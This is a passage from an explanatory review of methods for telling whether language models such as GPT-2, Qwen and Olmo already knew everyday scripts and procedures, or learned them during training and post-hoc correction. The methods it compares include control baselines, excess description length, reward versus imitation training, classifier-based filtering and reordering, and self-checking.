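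Zhong and colleagues classed a test fact as easy if any of these controls (the word-counting program or a blank or partly blank BERT) could learn to predict it, and as hard otherwise. Tuned prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is better evidence that BERT contained more factual knowledge than the handwritten templates had elicited, though a more sophisticated program might have predicted some of those facts too.

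The same division would work for scripts. Events that the blank GPT-2 also produces after training, such as going to the station, give little evidence of what pretraining supplied. Events that only the pretrained model produces are more informative, though it may have adapted some of them from related training scenarios.

### How much information the training supplied

Another approach is to measure how much a model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same zero-shot score and both improve with training. They suggest adding up how much worse the model predicts each new example than it will once training is over:

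EDL = Σ [ℓᵢ − L]

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the answer to example i using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. A well-predicted answer takes few bits. L is the average number of bits needed for a new example after training. The total is called the excess description length, and it estimates how much useful information the model took from the examples.

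Suppose two models both need 100 bits for a typical script before training and 60 afterwards. One drops to 60 after five scripts, so its total excess over 60 bits can't be much more than 5 × 40, or 200 bits. The other improves steadily over 3,000 scripts, with an average excess of 20 bits per script, for a total of 60,000. The first model probably already had knowledge of the scripts and needed a few examples to identify the task, while the second learned far more from the training. Scores taken only before and after training would not distinguish them.

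Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a format also causes a quick early improvement. A base model such as GPT-2 might therefore improve over the first few examples because it is learning to write short numbered events. Researchers would need to track the content of those events separately.

Some experiments restrict the training instead. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits of information from a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance. Such small changes can add little new knowledge. Sancheti and Rudinger's training could change all 774 million of GPT-2's parameters, so it could have added new knowledge as well as drawn out what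 the model already had.

Researchers still need a comparison to decide what counts as fast learning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small random fraction of a model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, and divides the resulting score by the score from training all the parameters. It then does the same with models of similar size that researchers believe lack the behaviour. A model that already had the behaviour should get closer to its score from full training than the others do.

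A model can also learn some facts faster than others. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on pairs of medical terms and identification codes. Early in training, the model learned pairs at a rate of 21.1% per pass through the data if it had shown some hidden knowledge of them beforehand, and 9.7% if it had not. But it kept learning the unfamiliar pairs through the twentieth pass, so a correct answer after long training is weak evidence of what the model knew at the start.

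### Rewarding valid procedures

Sancheti and Rudinger trained their models to imitate human examples by predicting the words in them. Chang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. Their model wrote eight procedures for each goal, and training made it more likely to write procedures like those with the highest rewards. The reward depended mainly on whether the small judge found a critical failure, with extra credit for a correctly numbered list and a suitable length.

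The judge could see the reference procedure, but the model could not. It had to learn from the rewards which of its own attempts were better. This makes it harder for the training to teach the model new content than when a model imitates complete examples.

The table shows the percentage of How2Bench procedures that passed before and after 1,000 training steps, and the gain in points when other judges scored the same answers.

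| Model | Before | After | Gain | Gain with GPT 5 as judge | Gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3 | 37.9 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

Most of the gain remained when Gemini was the judge. The small judge had learned from GPT 5's verdicts, not Gemini's, so the models had probably learned more than the small judge's quirks. The models' average scores on 12 unrelated tests, including mathematics and programming, changed by about a point or less.

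Imitation training on procedures from the same collection hardly helped. After one pass through 100,000 of them, three base models' scores changed by −0.3 to +1.2 points, and all three instruction-tuned models got worse. Olmo 3 7B Instruct fell by 8.2 points, possibly in part because its answers became about a quarter shorter. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model to reproduce one version of a procedure, while the judge accepts any version that works.

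This makes GPT-2's rise of 27 BLEU points harder to interpret. Imitation trains a model to predict the words that BLEU rewards, so some of GPT-2's improvement may be in style, although human raters found the trained scripts mostly relevant and in order. Chang and colleagues' models also received three worked examples in every prompt, so they had less to learn about format.

The two kinds of training also show that one failed attempt at training can't establish what a model knows. If the researchers had tried only imitation, they might have concluded that the Qwen models were already writing procedures about as well as they could.

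### The same training at different points in pretraining

Chang and colleagues then applied the same training recipe to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different stages of pretraining. They trained each version first by imitation and then with rewards. Imitation added between 3.39 and 5.36 points to every version. Reward training added 3.56 points to the version saved 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.33 points to the version saved at the end.

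This comparison comes closer to the control that was missing for GPT-2, because the early version could already write English and follow the format. In Chang and colleagues' formatting checks, 6.7% of the early version's lists had the wrong number of steps, compared with 3.4% at the end of pretraining. Fewer than 2% of lists from either version repeated a step exactly. Trouble writing lists can hardly explain a difference of nearly 17 points between the two versions' gains.

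Most of the difference between the versions did not show in their scores before this training. The early one passed 16.0% of the procedures and the last one 21.6%, a gap of less than 6 points. Adding the reported gains puts them at about 24% and 46% afterwards. The first pair of scores alone would suggest that the last 90% of pretraining had done little for the model's ability to write procedures.

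Chang and colleagues think the result supports the view that imitation mainly shapes the surface of a model's answers, while reward training amplifies abilities the model gained in pretraining. If the rewards had taught the procedures from scratch, the early version should have gained far more than it did.

However, the later version may have been better at learning. Rewards also work only when a model sometimes succeeds, since if all eight answers fail, there is nothing good to reinforce. A lack of successes probably isn't the whole explanation, because after imitation training the early version would have passed roughly 20% of the time and the last one 26%. If all goals were equally hard and the attempts independent, at least one of eight answers would pass for 83% of goals with the early version and 91% with the last. But some goals are much harder than others, and a larger share of a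 weak model's passes may be the judge's mistakes, so the early version probably had less to learn from than these figures suggest.

The type of training also doesn't show whether a model has gained a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a model can learn to do new things by imitating good enough examples. By contrast, reward training may only make existing behaviour more common, especially when it keeps the model close to its original version. The answer depends on whether the model could already produce the behaviour before training. Researchers could test this for Olmo by checking many of its answers from before the reward training to see whether any included valid procedures for the goals it later passed.

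### Training on one topic and testing on another

Training on a single topic gives more direct evidence about content. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B with rewards on all 14 topics, on science and technology alone, or on food and dining alone. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Training topics | All test topics | Food and dining | Crime and law | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
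| All 14 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 15.6 | 6.9 |
| Science and technology only | 9.4 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Food and dining only | 5.6 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

Training on science raised the score for legal procedures by 14.9 points, almost as much as training on all topics. The model can't have learned how to notify the co-owners of an apartment from science procedures. For food and dining, training on that topic helped only 0.6 points more than training on science. With about 500 test procedures per topic, chance could easily produce that difference. Qwen must therefore have already known most of what helped it pass in cooking and law before this training.

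But the result casts doubt on Chang and colleagues' claim that format can't explain the gains. They proposed the experiment because they reasoned that improvements in format should carry over to every topic, and most of the improvement from science training did. The model may have learned a general habit, such as stating temperatures and times. That involves more than layout, and it only works if the model knows a suitable temperature, but it isn't the same as learning more procedures. Training on food alone carried over less well, perhaps because recipes call for a narrower range of such details.

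Memorisation is a less likely explanation. Chang and colleagues removed test procedures that closely resembled anything in the training set. Their experiment with repeated web documents also suggests that training on a procedure does little to help a model write it. Up to ten repetitions raised Olmo 3 7B's pass rate by at most 3.3 points. The fully pretrained version gained 20.33 points from reward training, even though this training never showed it the reference procedures.

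## Correcting the output after generation

Even after training on human-written scripts, GPT-2 wrote a script in which a train passenger gets dressed twice and waits for the train after boarding it. To fix mistakes like these, Sancheti and Rudinger added a second stage that corrects GPT-2's scripts without changing the model. This stage removes events that don't belong, deletes repeats and reorders the rest. The corrections raised the scores, but the removal and reordering rely on two other models, both trained on human-written scripts, so the gain may reflect their knowledge more than GPT-2's.

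### Two classifiers and a sort

Both classifiers are versions of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. The relevance classifier predicts whether an event belongs to a scenario. Sancheti and Rudinger trained it on DeScript, pairing each scenario with its own events as correct examples and with events from other scenarios as wrong ones. It classified 84.5% of the validation examples correctly.

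To remove repeated events, they first tried a classifier that detects paraphrases, but it treated "open a faucet" and "close a faucet" as the same event, so they deleted only exact copies instead. "Pour some milk in the pot" and "pour the milk into the coffee pot" can therefore both stay in a script for making coffee. The rule also deletes some repeats that belong in a script. For example, someone washing dishes by hand may turn the tap on and off twice, but the script would keep only the first time.

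The order classifier receives a scenario and two events and predicts whether they are in the right order. It classified 83.9% of the validation examples correctly. The software runs it on every pair of events in a script and draws an arrow from the earlier event to the later one. It then arranges the events so that every arrow points forward, which is called a topological sort.

Suppose GPT-2 writes four events for baking a cake in this order: pour the batter into the pan, mix the batter, cool the cake, bake the cake. Four events make six pairs, and the classifier might give these answers:

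| Pair | Which comes first |
|---|---|
| pour, mix | mix |
| pour, cool | pour |
| pour, bake | pour |
| mix, cool | mix |
| mix, bake | mix |
| cool, bake | bake |

The sort finds an event with no arrow pointing to it. Only mixing qualifies, so it goes first, and the software then deletes it and its arrows. Pouring now has no arrow pointing to it, so it goes second. Baking and cooling follow in the same way, which puts the script in the right order.

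If the classifier makes one mistake and puts cooling before mixing, the arrows form a cycle from mixing to pouring to baking to cooling and back to mixing. Every event then has an arrow pointing to it, so the sort can't choose a first event. In such cases Sancheti and Rudinger keep GPT-2's order, which here still puts pouring the batter before mixing it, even though five of the classifier's six answers were right. About a third of the graphs for GPT-2 contained a cycle. A rule that discards less information would choose the order that contradicts the fewest answers, which in this example is the correct order because it contradicts only one.

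Other mistakes cause no cycle and go unnoticed. If the classifier's only error is to put pouring before mixing, the sort still runs normally and returns a script with those two events in the wrong order. In Sancheti and Rudinger's script for flying, the correction fixed one of GPT-2's errors by having the passenger board before sitting down, but introduced another by having the passenger present a boarding pass before getting it.

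If the classifier's errors were independent, only about 3% of eight-event scripts would be free of cycles, compared with 63% of four-event scripts. In fact, 66% of scripts had no cycles, so either many scripts were very short by this stage or the errors were usually consistent with a single order of events.

### The gain from each step

The table shows the results for the prompt "here is a sequence of events that happen while baking a cake:". The BLEU scores cover all 40 scenarios, and the human ratings cover one script for each of ten scenarios.

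| GPT-2's scripts | BLEU | Relevant events | Pairs in the right order | Missing events (1 is best, 4 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training only | 32.4 | 73.3% | 74.0% | 2.5 |
| Irrelevant events removed | 34.7 | – | – | – |
| Exact repeats also deleted | 35.1 | – | – | – |
| Events also reordered | 35.2 | 83.2% | 87.5% | 2.5 |

The method worked best with this prompt. Across all seven prompt forms, relevance rose from about 80% to 85% and correct order from 79% to 87%. With the bare prompt "baking a cake:", correct order fell from 88.5% to 86.1%. Gains in BLEU were small compared with the differences between groups of scenarios, but the full correction raised the average score for every prompt form with both GPT-2 and BART.

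Most of the rise in BLEU came from removing irrelevant events. Deleting text that matches no reference raises BLEU, and the penalty for short scripts is often mild. Reordering added only about 0.2 points on average and lowered the score for two prompt forms. BLEU is a poor measure of order, so an improvement that a reader would notice may not raise the score. The better order may not be due entirely to the sort, because the raters judged neighbouring events, and deleting an event gives the remaining ones new neighbours.

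The relevance classifier also did less well on GPT-2's scripts than its accuracy would suggest. If it had correctly classified 84.5% of both the relevant and the irrelevant events, relevance for the prompt in the table should have risen from 73.3% to about 94%, but it rose only to 83.2%. Its examples of irrelevant events came from other scenarios, whereas some of GPT-2's mistakes have the right topic but the wrong activity, such as "sit in front of coffee shop" in a script for making coffee. But most of the irrelevant events raters found were unrelated to the scenario, such as adding shampoo when washing dishes, and the classifier should have caught more of those.

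A classifier this inaccurate would make a better model's scripts worse. If 97 of every 100 events in the scripts were relevant, the classifier would delete about 15 relevant events and two or three irrelevant ones.

### Events that GPT-2 never wrote

The rating for missing events stayed the same for all seven prompt forms. Sancheti and Rudinger take this as a sign that the filter didn't remove important events. The rating couldn't have improved, because deleting and reordering events can't add a step that GPT-2 left out, such as mixing the batter.

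The example of taking the underground shows this most clearly. In GPT-2's version, someone drives to "the designated location", parks, walks in, finds a chair and watches a film. The filter removed everything except "walk into the designated area". Most of the deletions were justified, but what remains is a single vague event. The percentage of relevant events can hide this failure, since a script whose only event is relevant scores 100%.

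In GPT-2's script for cleaning up a flat, someone carries the flat to the bathroom, scrubs it and puts it in the dryer. GPT-2 seems to have treated the flat as something washable. The correction didn't change the script, so the relevance classifier accepted all of these events.

Some corrections made the scripts worse. A script for brushing teeth lost the step of turning on the tap. GPT-2's script for buying from a vending machine was mistakenly set in an ordinary shop, and in it the customer left, returned a card and left again. The correction deleted the second "leave the shop", so the script ended with the customer returning the card after leaving.

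### Fourteen new activities

To see whether the method worked beyond DeScript, Sancheti and Rudinger also rated five corrected scripts for each of 14 other activities. The table shows some of the results.

| Activity | Relevant events | Pairs in the right order | Missing events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to a club to dance | 100.0% | 93.5% | 1.4 |
| Taking out the trash | 88.5% | 92.3% | 2.2 |
| Buying from a vending machine | 77.1% | 81.3% | 3.4 |
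| Surfing the internet | 73.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 |
| Tying shoelaces | 65.8% | 66.7% | 3.6 |
| Making ginger paste | 41.5% | 85.7% | 3.4 |
| Average of all 14 | 77.1% | 83.0% | 2.6 |

The averages are only a little lower than for the DeScript scenarios. The method did worst on activities made up of small physical actions, such as tying shoelaces. People rarely describe such actions in writing, so GPT-2 may have learned little about them, but DeScript's fairly broad events also gave it few examples at that level of detail. The 85.7% score for ordering the steps of making ginger paste means little, because the raters counted only pairs in which both events were relevant, and there can't have been many.

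The corrected script that Sancheti and Rudinger print for surfing the internet is still about surfing at the beach. It has three events: rent a surfboard, get in the car and "go to the surfing". The filter removed the events about sunglasses and driving to the beach. Sancheti and Rudinger don't give ratings for these 14 activities before correction, so the table can't show how much the correction helped.

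### Turning free text into allowed actions

Huang and colleagues corrected plans for a different purpose, so that a simulated agent in VirtualHome could carry them out. The agent accepts only fixed commands. A person would understand "microwave the chocolate milk", but the simulator has no such action or object. Plans can also fail because they skip a necessary step, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

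Their method has three parts. First, a small language model compares each step of a plan with all 47,522 steps that the simulator allows. It turns every phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

C(a, b) = (f(a) · f(b)) / (‖f(a)‖ × ‖f(b)‖)

Here f(a) and f(b) are the embeddings of the two phrases. The software picks the allowed step with the best combination of this similarity and the probability the planning model gave to its own phrase. Second, it adds the allowed step to the prompt before the planning model writes the next one, so later steps follow from something the agent can do. Third, the prompt includes the plan for the most similar of 204 other tasks, such as shaving when the task is applying lotion.

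The table shows the results for 88 household tasks. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task.

| Plans | Executable | Judged correct | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B, as written | 18.1% | 64.9% | 7.2 |
| Codex 12B, corrected | 78.6% | 54.9% | 7.1 |
| GPT-3 175B, as written | 7.8% | 77.9% | 9.7 |
| GPT-3 175B, corrected | 73.1% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| People | 100.0% | 70.1% | 9.7 |

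The agent could carry out far more of the corrected plans, but people judged fewer of them correct. The standard errors for correctness are 5 to 8 points, so neither model's drop is conclusive by itself, but the two drops are similar in size. Huang and colleagues found that the method handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, because no single command covers them. It also stopped some plans too early when nothing in the simulator was close enough to the next step. On average, correction shortened GPT-3's plans by more than two steps.

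Human judges rated GPT-3's plans, before correction, the best in the table. Human-written plans scored lower partly because their writers had to use the simulator's limited commands. Judged only by executability, GPT-3 would have seemed to know almost nothing about housework, when its main problem was vocabulary.

Overlap with human-written plans would also have been a misleading measure. The corrected plans scored higher on it than the originals, at 0.25 against 0.17 for Codex and 0.24 against 0.18 for GPT-3. Human-written plans overlap with each other by at most 0.489. The corrected plans overlapped more because they used the same commands as the human plans, but people found them less useful than the originals.

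Huang and colleagues call the models "zero-shot planners" in the paper's title, meaning that they had no further training, but every prompt contained a complete plan for another task. This example affected the results, particularly for small models. The largest GPT-2 wrote executable plans for 39.4% of the tasks, more than GPT-3 did, largely because it often copied the example regardless of the task. For Codex, replacing the most similar example with a fixed one reduced executability from 78.6% to 50.9%, so a good part of the gain depended on human-written plans for related tasks.

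### Writing several scripts and choosing one

Another way to work around a model's mistakes is to have it write several scripts and keep the best. In *Distilling Script Knowledge from Large Language Models for Constrained Language Planning*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this on goals with a special condition, such as making a cake for diabetics. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, wrote correct scripts for 97 of 100 ordinary goals but only 69 of 100 goals with a condition, and its script for the diabetic cake included sugar.

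Their filter uses embeddings to compare each script with its own goal and with related goals, such as making a cake for a wedding or in a microwave. It scores scripts higher if they mention the goal's condition, and keeps a script only if its own goal is the best match. This raised accuracy from 69% to 95%. Keeping scripts that contained the words of the condition gave 93%, so a keyword check alone was enough for most of the gain.

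Yuan and colleagues found that two scripts per goal were enough. If each script had an independent 31% chance of being wrong, at least one of the two would be right for 90% of goals. A perfect filter could do no better than that on average, so the reported 95% is surprisingly high. The test had only 100 goals, so chance could explain the difference.

The result is fairly good evidence that InstructGPT already had the knowledge. The filter can't write scripts, and Yuan and colleagues note that it doesn't improve the model itself, so InstructGPT must have written the correct ones, even if not every time. But its prompts also contained two wikiHow scripts for similar goals. Before asking how to make a chocolate cake, the researchers showed it how to make a cake and a cupcake.

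They then used the method to produce 55,000 scripts and trained smaller models on them. A T5 with 3 billion parameters wrote correct scripts for 56% of the test goals, compared with 14% after training on wikiHow. *PlaSma* (2023) also trained small models on scripts from large ones. The score of a small model trained this way partly measures what the large model knew.

Choosing among finished scripts has the same limit as filtering events. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) explains that evaluation can't recover a good answer if none of the candidates is good. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) therefore had models revise their answers as well as choose among them. For each of 1,055 coding problems, the same model wrote five programs, looked for faults in them and picked the best. If the candidates seemed unreliable, it repaired the best two, wrote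 one new program and chose again.

Gemma 4 31B's first five attempts were all wrong on 117 problems, and the method found a correct answer to 18 of these. For Qwen3-32B, it found a correct answer to 7 of 215 such problems. But Gemma also gave a wrong final answer to 18 problems it had already written a correct program for, and Qwen did so for 8. Both models still scored about one point higher than with a method that only chose among the first five programs.

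The extra programs might have helped even without the feedback, since they gave a model three more chances to succeed. A comparison with eight independent attempts would show how much the feedback contributed. The software could also run each program on public tests, but an ordinary cake script has no equivalent tests.

### Models that check their own steps

For scripts, the checker usually has to rely on its own knowledge. In *StepBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote plans without a critical failure for 92.1% of goals, but Rahmani and colleagues found that it identified a wrong step in someone else's procedure only 66.5% of the time. The tasks differ, and some wrong steps were hard to spot because they came from procedures in the same category. Even so, a model that writes good plans may be a poor judge of individual steps, and asking it to correct its own work could introduce errors.

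Self-correction works better when the prompt states the rules. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The model wrote a plan, checked whether each move was allowed, and tried again if it found a fault. Accuracy on puzzles with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. Earlier studies had found that models approved too many of their own bad plans. Bohnet and colleagues attribute their better results partly to a prompt that spelled out the conditions for every move.

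The gain is strong evidence that Gemini could do more with those rules than a single attempt showed. It is weaker evidence about scripts, because a model asked how to bake a cake isn't given a list of conditions. To notice that the batter is missing, the model has to know that a cake needs batter, and if it didn't know that when writing the script, it probably won't know it when checking.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested checking without such rules on 100 recordings of people doing tasks in a simulated home. One model marked unnecessary or missing actions and another revised the sequence. In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the errors, and 93% of its objections were justified. With repeated rounds, the pair of models that found the most errors caught 90%, but only 80% of their objections were justified.

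After three rounds, 96.5% of the sequences had stopped changing. The checker flagged no further errors in these sequences, but they could still be incorrect. In a mistake similar to the problem with washing dishes, it marked picking up another plate as an unnecessary repeat when someone was setting a table.

### Whose knowledge the corrected score measures

In Sancheti and Rudinger's method, GPT-2 supplies the events, so credit for an event that survives the filter belongs partly to GPT-2. The classifier's answers alone determine the order when the graph has no cycle, because every pair of events has an arrow and only one order fits them all. Shuffling GPT-2's events before the sort would then give the same order, unless the classifier's answers depend on which event it receives first. GPT-2's own order survives only in the third of cases where the graph has a cycle, or where the classifier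 happens to produce the same order.

The classifiers were also trained more. GPT-2 made one pass through the DeScript training sequences, while the relevance classifier made ten passes through its examples and the order classifier made five. Both classifiers also had RoBERTa's pretraining. The rise in correct order from 74.0% to 87.5% is good evidence that a model can learn the order of everyday events from DeScript and general text, but it is mostly evidence about RoBERTa rather than GPT-2.

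*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) shows how much the choice of checker can matter. Several small models wrote plans for household tasks in VirtualHome, and a checker then removed, moved or added steps. The table shows the average number of errors per plan for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with different checkers.

| Checker | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
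| None | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B itself | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

Llama generated the original output in every row, but Claude's corrections reduced the order errors far more than Llama's own corrections did, so the additional improvement should be credited to Claude.

The measure also overstates how much the order improved. It counts every position where a plan differs from the reference, plus every step beyond the reference's length. A 16-step plan with no step in the right place has 16 order errors, and cutting it to ten steps reduces the count to ten even if every remaining step is still in the wrong place. Much of Claude's gain may therefore come from shortening the plans.

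The number of missing actions hardly changed, although the checker could add steps. In the paper's example, it adds a missing tea bag to a plan for making tea. The count may have missed some useful additions because it compares actions by their wording. But added steps make the score even harder to interpret, because they reflect the checker's knowledge rather than that of the model that wrote the plan.

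A fairer test would apply the same correction to models with different amounts of prior knowledge. Sancheti and Rudinger used the same scripts to train a GPT-2 with no pretraining, but they don't report its scores after correction. If correction raised its BLEU score as much as the pretrained model's, the gain would not be evidence of what GPT-2 had learned in pretraining. If the pretrained model gained more, its output probably contained more events worth keeping. BART's results hint at the second outcome, because correction raised its low scores by an average of only 1.0 point, compared with 2.3 for GPT-2. The partly pretrained versions of Olmo that Chang and colleagues used would make an even better comparison, since the early ones could already write lists.

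Researchers could then replace the trained classifiers with the model that writes the scripts. It would write a script, check it and revise it, with no human-written scripts in any prompt. For comparison, the model would also make the same number of fresh attempts without any checking. If the revised scripts were better than the fresh attempts, the model would have shown knowledge that its first answers left out, and that knowledge could not have come from another model. People should rate the results for missing events as well as for relevance and order, so that a script cut down to one event doesn't get a top score.
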